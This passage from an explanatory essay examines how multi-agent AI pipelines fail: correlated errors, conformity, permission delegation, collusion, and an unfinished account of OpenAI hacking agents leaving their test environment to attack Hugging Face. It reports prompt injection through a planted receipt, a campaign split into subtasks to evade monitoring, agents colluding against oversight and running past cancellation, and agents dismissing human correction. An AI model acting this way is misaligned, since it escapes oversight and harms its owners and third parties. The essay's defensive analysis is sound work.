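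Wherever the check happens, it should cover the whole result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three categories of failure to three places for checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for the finished work. It adds that checking each component can't replace checking the system, since accidents can arise even when every component works as designed. This happened with Amazon's two Enactors.

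### When the first answer is wrong

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed or revised the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 programming, logic and school examination questions.

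Barrak concludes, without a statistical test, that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. The totals below follow from the published rates. The figures for wrong plans are averages over every arrangement that used the same planner.

| Planner, executor, critic | Wrong plans | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | About 201 | 155 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | About 103 | 88 |
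| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | About 63 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | About 201 | 80 |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | About 63 | 67 |

The last two rows use the same three models in opposite orders. Putting the strongest model first led to 13 fewer mistakes than putting it last, which supports Barrak's conclusion. In the first three rows, copies of the same model corrected few of the planner's errors. Two more copies of GPT-4o removed about 25% of them, and two more copies of Gemini removed about 5%. Claude and Gemini together removed 60% of GPT-4o's errors, but they are also better at these questions, so the gain didn't come only from using different models. Gemini alone made 65 mistakes, fewer than either mixed chain.

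Later stages can also hide weak evidence from earlier ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though no later agent had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

### What structured handoffs can catch

In a structured handoff, an agent fills in a form with fixed fields instead of writing free text. Barrak compared chains that had structured handoffs, defined roles and saved records with simple chains that passed along only the question and a one-letter answer. The structured version was better by an average of 17 percentage points on programming, 4 on examinations and less than 2 on logic. The largest gain was on programming with three copies of Claude, from 61.4% to 97.6%. The structured version did slightly worse in five of the 24 comparisons.

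The handoffs probably explain only a small part of that largest gain. Claude answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly when alone, but 96% when it was the planner in a structured chain. The planner comes first, so it had received nothing from another agent, and something in the new instructions must have helped it. The structured chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model, and in the heavier settings they took 20 to 25 seconds per question.

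A simpler argument for forms is that they make gaps visible. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate paragraph that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, those two fields would be empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask.

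Ordinary software can check such a form without sharing a language model's blind spots. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules at each handoff that look for missing fields and for names or figures that change between agents. But these rules can't detect a plausible entry that is false. If an agent invents a departure airport, the form will be complete but the ticket will be wrong.

### Five votes from one model

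Another common safeguard is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents vote on whether a claim is valid, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three err on the same claim. The probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Suppose five checkers are each wrong 20% of the time and decide by majority vote. If they judge independently, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases. If they always make the same judgement, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, just as a single checker would be. If they share a single judgement in 60% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is wrong in 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5.8% of cases, or about 14%.

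Adding voters can't bring the error rate below 12%, because the 60% of cases in which they share a judgement produce that much error on their own. The owner would do better to make the votes less alike.

### Different models, similar mistakes

The obvious way to avoid shared errors is to use different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' mistakes differ. Using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, they took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

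| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

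This 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, unlike the 60% in the voting example. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Suppose a checker works out its own answer and objects when it differs from the first agent's. If the checker is wrong on half of the questions the first agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it approves 30% of the first agent's mistakes. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest.

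Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade other models. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In several cases, the overrating was greatest for models from the grader's own company. Reid and colleagues recommend that owners find out which agents share a model, training data or prompting style, especially where one evaluates another. An owner that has past cases with known outcomes can also count how many of the worker's mistakes each candidate checker would have approved.

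### Approval in series or in parallel

Systems of checkers also differ in whether every checker must approve or one approval is enough. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared these two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in what they called a polyarchy, any one decision-maker can approve it. A hierarchy lets fewer bad projects through than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

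Suppose an insurer receives 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones. A checking agent approves 90% of the valid claims and, by mistake, 20% of the invalid ones.

| Arrangement | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90 | 20 |
| Two independent checkers, both must approve | 171 | 4 |
| Two independent checkers, either may approve | 9 | 36 |
| Two checkers that always agree, either rule | 90 | 20 |

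Compared with using one checker, requiring both approvals causes 81 more wrongful refusals and prevents 16 wrongful payments. Requiring both is worthwhile if paying an invalid claim does more than about five times as much harm as refusing a valid one. If it does less, accepting either approval is better. But if the checkers always agree, the second one changes nothing under either rule, and the owner doesn't get the protection it expected to pay for.

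### A supervisor with the shopkeeper's weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real case of approval in series. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and a manager, which was a second agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. It ran on the same model as Claudius.

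Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and the number of items given away halved. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of a customer, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole revenue from a sale. Some nights the two agents talked until morning and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

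Their shared weaknesses were clearest when an engineer asked to lock in a price now for a large amount of onions in January. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

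The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager. It attributes many of the agents' problems to their training to be helpful, which Cash also received. But the case can't show how much the shared model mattered, because Anthropic changed several things at once and doesn't report trying a manager built on a different model, which might have approved the onion contract too.

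Two other changes worked better. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery promises. Checking a supplier's website gave Claudius information that neither copy of the model already had, whereas Cash largely shared Claudius's opinions. Anthropic also gave clothing and other branded goods to a separate agent, Clothius, so that each agent had a clear job.

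### Giving in to the majority

So far, the voters and checkers have decided separately. If agents see one another's answers first, they can end up making the same mistake even if they started with different views. According to *CONCAT* (2026), experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues found that repeated wrong answers can draw a model away from a correct one, and that larger or more confident models resist better.

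*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks. Each model answered questions first alone and then after seven supposed participants all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the others in the model's own group, for example as fellow AI assistants or members of "Group Blue", and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in another group. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the 13.3% rate to 6.7%.

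An owner's agents usually look to one another like members of the same group, so the higher figure may apply to them. Soffer and colleagues also tested whether one dissenter would reduce conformity. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people, a single ally who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A correct ally from the models' own group hardly changed their rate, which was 16.4%. Reid and colleagues suggest adding a devil's advocate to agents' discussions, but this may help agents less than it helps people.

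Blind voting is a more direct way to keep agents from copying one another. Each agent commits to an answer before it sees any other, and software counts the answers. Blind voting can't remove mistakes the agents share from training. If discussion follows, each agent should probably still be able to see its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, switched to a unanimous majority's wrong answer 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't.

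### When discussion beats a vote

Blind voting isn't enough when no agent has all the facts, as in the hidden-profile experiments. Discussion can then correct a wrong first majority. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out when to expect this, using a model in which each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement.

Suppose an agent sees that the majority disagrees with its private answer. With probability *c*, it withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer, and it then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Otherwise it speaks up. Visible disagreement makes agents reconsider, and *γ* measures how strongly this favours the correct answer on balance. If nearly every agent starts out wrong, each round multiplies the small share that is privately right by

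1 − *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*γ*.

The correct minority grows if this is above 1, which means that *c* must be below the critical rate

*c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the critical rate is about 55%. If agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, the correct minority grows by 27% a round at first. If they withhold it 80% of the time, the minority shrinks by 28% a round and the group settles on the error.

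Mansuri and colleagues then tested nine language models, asking each agent for its private answer in a separate query and telling it that nobody would see the reply. On three of four sets of problems, the further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion helped. The pattern on the fourth was unclear. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit of discussion, and telling them to value cohesion reduced it. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit. Forcing them to always state their private answer helped only one of four models, because the other three already did so.

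Reasoning made models more independent in Soffer and colleagues' tests, but it reduced the benefit of discussion in Mansuri and colleagues' tests. Models that reasoned were more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer, and they mostly shared evidence for the answer they already favoured. The tasks may explain the difference. Reasoning helps an agent defend an answer it can work out alone, but in a hidden-profile problem the agent needs facts that only others have. An owner could combine the methods by collecting blind answers, having every agent report the evidence for and against its answer, and then holding a second blind vote. Mansuri and colleagues didn't test that sequence.

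### The 93 people who never existed

Using different models gives little protection against errors if they all rely on the same false record. The AI Village is a public experiment in which the research group AI Digest gives several agents their own computers, a group chat and notes files that serve as their memory. AI Digest picks the models and runs the whole system. In spring 2025 the agents, with AI Digest's approval, set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By the later weeks, the agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

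AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* tells what happened when they needed guests:

1. o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up.
2. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.
3. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts.
4. Several people told them that the list had never existed, but they went on searching.
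5. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

The agents eventually gave up, and 23 people came to the event anyway. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a staff member said the likely cause was that one agent had hallucinated the lost contacts and all of the agents had then recorded the claim in their memories.

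Using models from three companies didn't help, because one model invented the list and the others copied it. AI Digest observes that o3 made things up more often than the other models, which tended to take claims at face value and save them as facts. Sonnet's empty file made matters worse because the filename looked like evidence that someone had once exported 93 contacts.

*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, traces such episodes to how the agents store their memories. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to write down, and it condenses its memory file when the file gets too long. Conclusions often survive this process without the doubts attached to them. If several agents have saved the same conclusion, they treat their agreement as further proof. In a later project, the charity Heifer International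 sent a polite and probably automated rejection of a tool the agents had built. The agents saved it as a sign of approval, and by the end they were telling others that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Human correction can fail for the same reason. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, then interpreted the humans' denial that it existed as gaslighting. The agents had logs of their search, but these were only evidence that they had searched, not that the document existed.

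An owner could require every saved claim to name its source, such as a file or the agent that first reported it, and have software confirm that the file exists and isn't empty. Four entries that led back to one message from o3 would then count as one. Nobody has tested this in the Village, but it doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. An owner with sole control can also delete a false entry from every agent's memory at once, which is a stronger correction than a message in the chat.

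## Limits and responsibility lost when work is divided

A group of agents can break a rule that each agent would have followed working alone on the whole job. The rule often applies to the finished work, so an agent that handles one part may not notice that its part breaks the rule. Dividing the work also makes it harder to tell which actions the owner authorised and which agent caused a harm.

### A consultancy and a software team

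*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical limit. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic.

In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy received a client's request for a proposal. The researchers based these requests on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its profit from consumer lending by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include low-income households and some minority groups, who often extend their loans or pay late fees. The team's managers, specialists and "interns" emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them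 before writing its own proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager agent divided the work among coding agents, which had to get a colleague's approval for their code. One task was to write a program that recommends the 50 news articles likely to attract the most views, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

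The researchers measured the software results directly, using views and false articles, or treatment costs and missed sepsis cases. Seven language models graded the proposals on two scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their grades. Proposals scored higher on the business scale for specific advice, fast results and value to the client. The ethics scale had eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, including privacy and freedom from discrimination.

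### Better business, worse ethics

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams generally did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents averaged 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and refusals averaged 6.86. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The bank's request produced one of the largest differences between the single agent and the team. Shen and colleagues' summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which converts the grades to a scale from 0 to 1, gives the single agent 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, and the team 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. One team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, steering them towards repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to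 defend the plan to regulators.

The business scores partly reflect a grading rule that penalised proposals for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one. The ethics gap doesn't depend on that rule, and it also appeared in human ratings. Shen and colleagues asked people to judge 74 proposals by what they would do if carried out, without revealing whether a team or a single agent had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The human raters were paid members of the public, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how much they would have agreed with one another.

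### How a team loses sight of a limit

One of the news programs shows how a limit can be lost when agents divide the work. The team promised in its documentation to "minimize spread of misinformation", but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. That order would have suited a list of articles to investigate, but it meant that 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The single agent also missed the 5% target, but its code penalised false articles.

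In the consultancy, agents with a broad view of the project sometimes raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, simply did their part. Colleagues often ignored emails raising concerns. If an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and sent their work to agents that were still contributing. The communication director therefore heard mostly from agents that had gone along with the plan. Some agents recognised a problem but added caveats to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' training to be helpful, which the agents also applied to requests from each other.

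The size of each subtask can also affect whether an orchestrator blocks a risky task. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks with a risk of harm, in which an orchestrator running on GPT-5 gave instructions to an agent that operated a computer. The orchestrator blocked 5 of the tasks when it delegated a couple of steps at a time, and 15, still fewer than one in five, when it had to delegate the whole job at once. A complete plan to log in to a bank and transfer money reveals the danger, but an instruction to click on a button doesn't.

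Attackers can use the same weakness on purpose. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a hacking group had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign from its parts. An owner that checks each agent's record separately could miss accidental harm for the same reason.

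### What narrowed the gap

The software team already had peer approval as a safeguard, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without looking for conflicts with their own work. Shen and colleagues report that remedies based on simple review did not close the gap in their experiments.

The experiments also included 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in a hierarchy, around a hub, as equals or at random. The arrangement made little difference. Some versions included agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics. Replacing these with ordinary agents improved the ethics scores but lowered the business scores.

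Changing the model had a much larger effect. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | No significant change |

On the news task, single agents and teams improved by similar amounts with Opus 4.5, so the gap between them remained. Averages can also hide bad individual results. In the consultancy tasks about a car plant and an election, a few Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

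Claude Sonnet 4 had similar gaps to Opus 4.1, but Shen and colleagues found no such gap in the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams. GPT-5-mini teams did worse on business than single agents, partly because the teams often failed to send emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers claim only that realistic situations exist in which a model follows its developer's specification when working alone but not as part of an organisation. They don't claim that this happens with every model, or that their scores capture everything that makes conduct ethical. Even so, an owner can't assume that a team is safe because its model passed a test when working alone.

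An owner could have software copy the overall limit into every subtask, though Shen and colleagues don't report testing this. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system, starting in an isolated environment with few agents and little freedom to act. The owner can then introduce faults, such as a missing agent or two tools that give contradictory results, and see whether the system recovers.

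### A budget that no agent exceeds

Some limits apply to a total, so every agent can stay within its own limit while the group breaks the shared one. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) gives the example of a trip with a $2,800 budget, where separate components choose the flights, hotel and attractions.

Suppose each of the three costs follows a bell curve with an average of $800 and a standard deviation of $100. If the costs vary independently, the total stays below about $2,685 on 95% of trips, which is within budget. If they rise and fall together, as they might in a holiday season, that figure rises to about $2,893. The agents and their individual costs are the same in both cases, so testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

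Dividing the budget equally doesn't solve the problem. Each agent would get about $933, and if the costs were independent, at least one would exceed its share on 25% of trips, even though the total would exceed $2,800 on only 1%. Smaller safety margins would work if costs were independent, but not when prices rise together. In the paper's system, the orchestrator estimates a high but plausible total and checks that estimate again once it knows the attractions. A sole owner can easily add this check because it can see every agent's spending.

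### When an agent lends its authority

An agent can also misuse its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, which translates programs into code a computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user told it to save output under the name of a billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the billing records.

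*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as an agent using its right to a resource at the request of a user who lacks that right. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask an agent with access to list everyone's salary.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Customers have no access to an insurer's bank account, yet a customer with a valid claim should receive money from it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) instead bases the test on whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. By this test, an insurer's agent that pays a valid claim acts properly, whereas the compiler was a confused deputy.

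The danger remains even when all the agents have one owner, because they still act for customers, junior staff and managers, who have different rights. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially vulnerable because these models tend to trust requests from other agents.

### One payment request, with and without narrower permissions

Suppose an insurer lets its agents pay small claims without human approval. An orchestrator gives each claim to an assessment agent, which tells a payout agent what to pay. A customer claims $400 for spoiled food, but one of the attached receipts contains a planted sentence stating that head office has approved another $4,000, payable to a different account.

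In the first version of this system, all three agents inherit the finance department's permissions, so each can pay any sum to any account:

1. The orchestrator gives the claim to the assessment agent.
2. The assessment agent reads the planted sentence, accepts it as genuine, and asks the payout agent to make both payments.
3. The payout agent has permission to make both payments, so it pays $4,400 in total.

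The records show two payments by an agent with permission to pay, although nobody entitled to approve the $4,000 had asked for it.

In the second version, ordinary software creates the orchestrator's permissions from the insurer's policy records before any agent reads the receipts. Each agent can pass on only the permissions it has, and can narrow them. All the permissions below apply only to this claim and the customer's registered bank account.

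| Agent | What it may do | Payment limit | Further handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read, pay and delegate | $500 | 2 |
| Assessment agent | Read, pay and delegate | $500 | 1 |
| Payout agent | Pay | $400 | 0 |

The assessment agent may still treat the planted sentence as true, but it can't authorise a payment to the other account because it has no such permission to pass on. If the payout agent attempts the payment anyway, the software blocks it. The customer still receives the $400.

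The reasoning holds for a chain of any length. Let *C*₀ be the original set of permissions and *C*ᵢ the set after *i* handoffs. If *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ at every handoff, meaning that each set contains only permissions from the previous one, then no later agent can have a permission that was not in *C*₀.

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built software that enforces this rule. The software restricts an action's purpose, data type, operation, destination and number of further handoffs. The payment limit in the example is an extra condition that an insurer could add. In 45 tests with planted instructions, one model attempted what the attacker wanted 42 times and another 44 times, but the software blocked every attempt. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, it reduced the leakage rate from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed their tasks.

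Narrow permissions can't show whether a permitted action is justified. If the food was worth only $300, the system will still pay the $400 that the customer claimed. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a similar limit for confidential data. Software that ignores what an agent sends and how much can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. It also can't correct permissions that were too broad from the start.

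Checking actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Fifty false claims of $400 could each pass every check and together cost the insurer $20,000. As with the travel budget, some part of the system has to keep track of the total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

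### Agents that outlive their task

Permissions can also last too long. Suppose the customer withdraws the claim and the insurer stops the orchestrator, but the payout agent's job is still in a queue. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that such an agent may run after the cancellation. It could then pay the withdrawn claim.

Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an orchestrator should also stop every agent it launched. But an inactive agent might miss the signal, so the owner needs a second safeguard. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' design, withdrawing one agent's permissions also withdraws those of every agent below it in the chain, and the software checks the whole chain before each action. The payout agent may still become active later, but it won't be able to make payments. Amazon's delayed Enactor had no such check at the moment it acted.

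Time limits and a cap on the number of running agents can reduce the damage from agents the owner has lost track of. These controls matter even if every agent readily accepts shutdown. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents, which accept correction, can be collectively incorrigible. For example, a group of agents that would all stop if told to might continue its work because nobody told the last one, an abandoned payout agent.

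### More approvals than people can review

Human approval is another safeguard, but agents can produce decisions faster than people can check them. Suppose an insurer receives 3,000 claims in a day after a storm, and a proper review takes four minutes. One person can review 120 claims in eight hours, so the insurer needs 25 reviewers. If it has only five, they can spend an average of 48 seconds on each claim.

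Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers under such pressure come to trust the system too much, approve requests by reflex, and gradually lose the skills to judge them. The insurer may not notice, because its records still show a human approval for every payment. Reviewers also struggle to reconstruct a decision when the reasons are spread across several agents' records. They may rely on an agent's summary, as Allianz's claims handlers do, and miss anything the summary leaves out.

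Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less urgent agents or bring in more people. Software can approve low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, leaving reviewers more time for serious or unusual ones. The rules should also apply to related actions taken together. Otherwise an agent can avoid review by dividing one large action into small ones, as the retailer's stock agent did with its $9,999 orders.

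An owner can measure how well its reviewers are coping by adding cases with known mistakes to their work. If an insurer's reviewers catch 45 of 50 bad claims on a quiet day but only 20 of 50 after a storm, the insurer knows how much protection it has lost. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or reverse its actions, since spotting a problem is of little use if they can only approve or reject the next request.

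### Who answers for a harm, and which agent caused it

Outsiders can more easily tell whom to hold responsible when one organisation owns every agent. A customer who receives too small a payout can complain to the insurer without finding out which of its seven agents made the mistake. The insurer may still have a dispute with the company that supplied the model, but the customer doesn't have to settle it.

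Responsibility can be less clear within the insurer. If several agents use one shared account, the records may not show whom each agent acted for. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every step in a chain of delegation carry cryptographic proof linking its authority to a human's permission. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity and a named person who answers for it.

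Even with these records, it may be unclear what caused a harm. In one of Shen and colleagues' news projects, a coding agent received no instructions about misinformation and devised a method that maximised it. A second agent approved the method, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. One could blame the incomplete instructions, the code or the approval, and correcting any one of them might have prevented the result.

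A natural way to test whether an agent's action caused a harm is to rerun the task with that action corrected and see whether the harm disappears. The owner should repeat each rerun several times, because language-model agents can behave differently each time. Even reliable results may not identify a single responsible agent. If a coverage agent and a payout agent each subtract the same $100 excess, correcting either one fixes the payment, so both appear responsible. If two checkers wrongly approve a claim and either approval is enough to pay it, the claim is still paid when only one is corrected, and the test misses both errors.

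Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that the outcome is attributable only to the participating agents as a group. They recommend deciding in advance which people answer for each process, approval and safeguard, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake. The person responsible can then look for the change that would best prevent a repeat, even if no agent was clearly at fault. For the double deduction, that change could be a sentence in the prompts specifying which agent subtracts the excess. The insurer could also require both checkers to approve, but that alone wouldn't have stopped this payment, so it would need to give at least one of them better evidence too.

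## Cooperation among agents against their principal

An agent that checks another agent's work is useful only if it reports what it finds. If it hides the other agent's wrongdoing, the two are colluding against their owner, and requiring both to approve a payment gives no protection.

### What collusion needs

Agents with the same owner can collude if they in practice pursue an objective that differs from the owner's, have a way to communicate, and have reason to expect one another to join in. An owner can create all three conditions unintentionally.

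Agents can acquire a shared objective through training. If an insurer trains all its claims agents on a score from software that checks whether a finished file looks complete, the payout agent and the audit agent may both learn to aim for files that pass. An audit note about a mistake would then make that aim harder for both agents to achieve.

Agents can communicate through shared infrastructure even if their owner never gave them a messaging tool. For example, they can leave notes for one another in a shared folder, job queue or memory.

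Cooperation is easier to expect among agents that share a model, because copies with similar prompts tend to make similar choices. Suppose three agents must all stay silent to hide an overpayment, and each is willing to do so half the time. All three stay silent one time in eight if they decide independently, but half the time if they always decide alike. An owner that relies on at least one agent to speak up is therefore less safe with three copies of one model than with three agents that decide independently.

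*Colosseum* (2026) tested collusion in teams of language-model agents with a joint objective. It measured the damage as regret, which is how far the team's result falls short of the best cooperative plan. When some agents had a secret channel, most of the models tended to collude without being told to. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then chose actions that didn't harm the team, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". An owner could therefore overestimate the damage if it judges agents only by their messages, or miss a plan that hasn't yet succeeded if it looks only at results.

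### Side deals between a supervisor and a worker

Economists have studied collusion inside firms since the 1980s. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published 1986) models a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The worker chooses how hard to work. The supervisor learns something about the worker's effort that the principal can't see, and reports to the principal.

In one of his examples, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and counts the faulty ones. The firm knows only that the pieces have arrived, and the engineer can understate the number of faults. If side deals are impossible, the firm can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the firm can base the worker's pay on the report.

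Now suppose the worker loses $10 for each reported fault, and the sample contains four. The worker could give the engineer $20 to report none, which would leave each of them $20 better off. The firm might try to prevent this by rewarding the engineer for reporting faults, but no reward solves the problem if the two can make any secret deal they like:

| Engineer's reward per fault | What the pair can do |
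|---|---|
| Less than $10 | Hide the faults, since each report costs them money overall |
| Exactly $10 | Report the faults but use the rewards to repay the worker's fines, so the worker has no reason to be careful |
| More than $10 | Produce more faults, since each report earns them money overall |

Tirole concludes that the supervisor is useless in this extreme case. The firm can do better if it later observes something related to quality, such as customer returns, and bases the engineer's pay on that.

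Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, modelled a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring, so the supervisor has nothing to misreport. In an insurer's pipeline, the equivalent would be an audit agent that approves files without opening them. The owner could detect this from the agent's access records.

### Agents that cannot pay each other

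Much of Tirole's model fits a pipeline of AI agents. An audit agent sees details that its owner doesn't and can leave them out of its summary, and the owner may have little other information.

Side payments fit AI agents less well, because the agents have no money. But Tirole expected most side payments in real firms to take forms other than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their employees when managers wanted information. AI agents can also exchange favours, such as approving each other's work.

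AI agents may not even need favours. Tirole's supervisor cares only about income, so a fixed wage removes the reason to lie. An audit agent with a fixed score may still have learned to want the same outcome as the payout agent, in which case it would hide a mistake for free. (The manager of Anthropic's shop approved bad deals without any such motive, because it shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses.)

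This difference affects which remedies will work. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce side deals, which may be one reason firms hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. An owner of AI agents can go further and start a new audit agent for every file, with no memory of past favours. But the new copy has had the same training, so this won't help if the collusion comes from a shared objective, though using a different model might. The owner can also have people recheck some files and score the audit agent on the mistakes it missed. Having the agents score each other is riskier, because two agents that can communicate can agree on what to report.

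### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant each to work alone. The public broadcaster KQED noted that the models' instructions to hack did not include leaving the test environment.

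The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. Together they give this sequence:

1. In May, agents in training began to leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. One note asked for a missing file.
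2. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using such notes in an ExploitGym test. They let the test continue.
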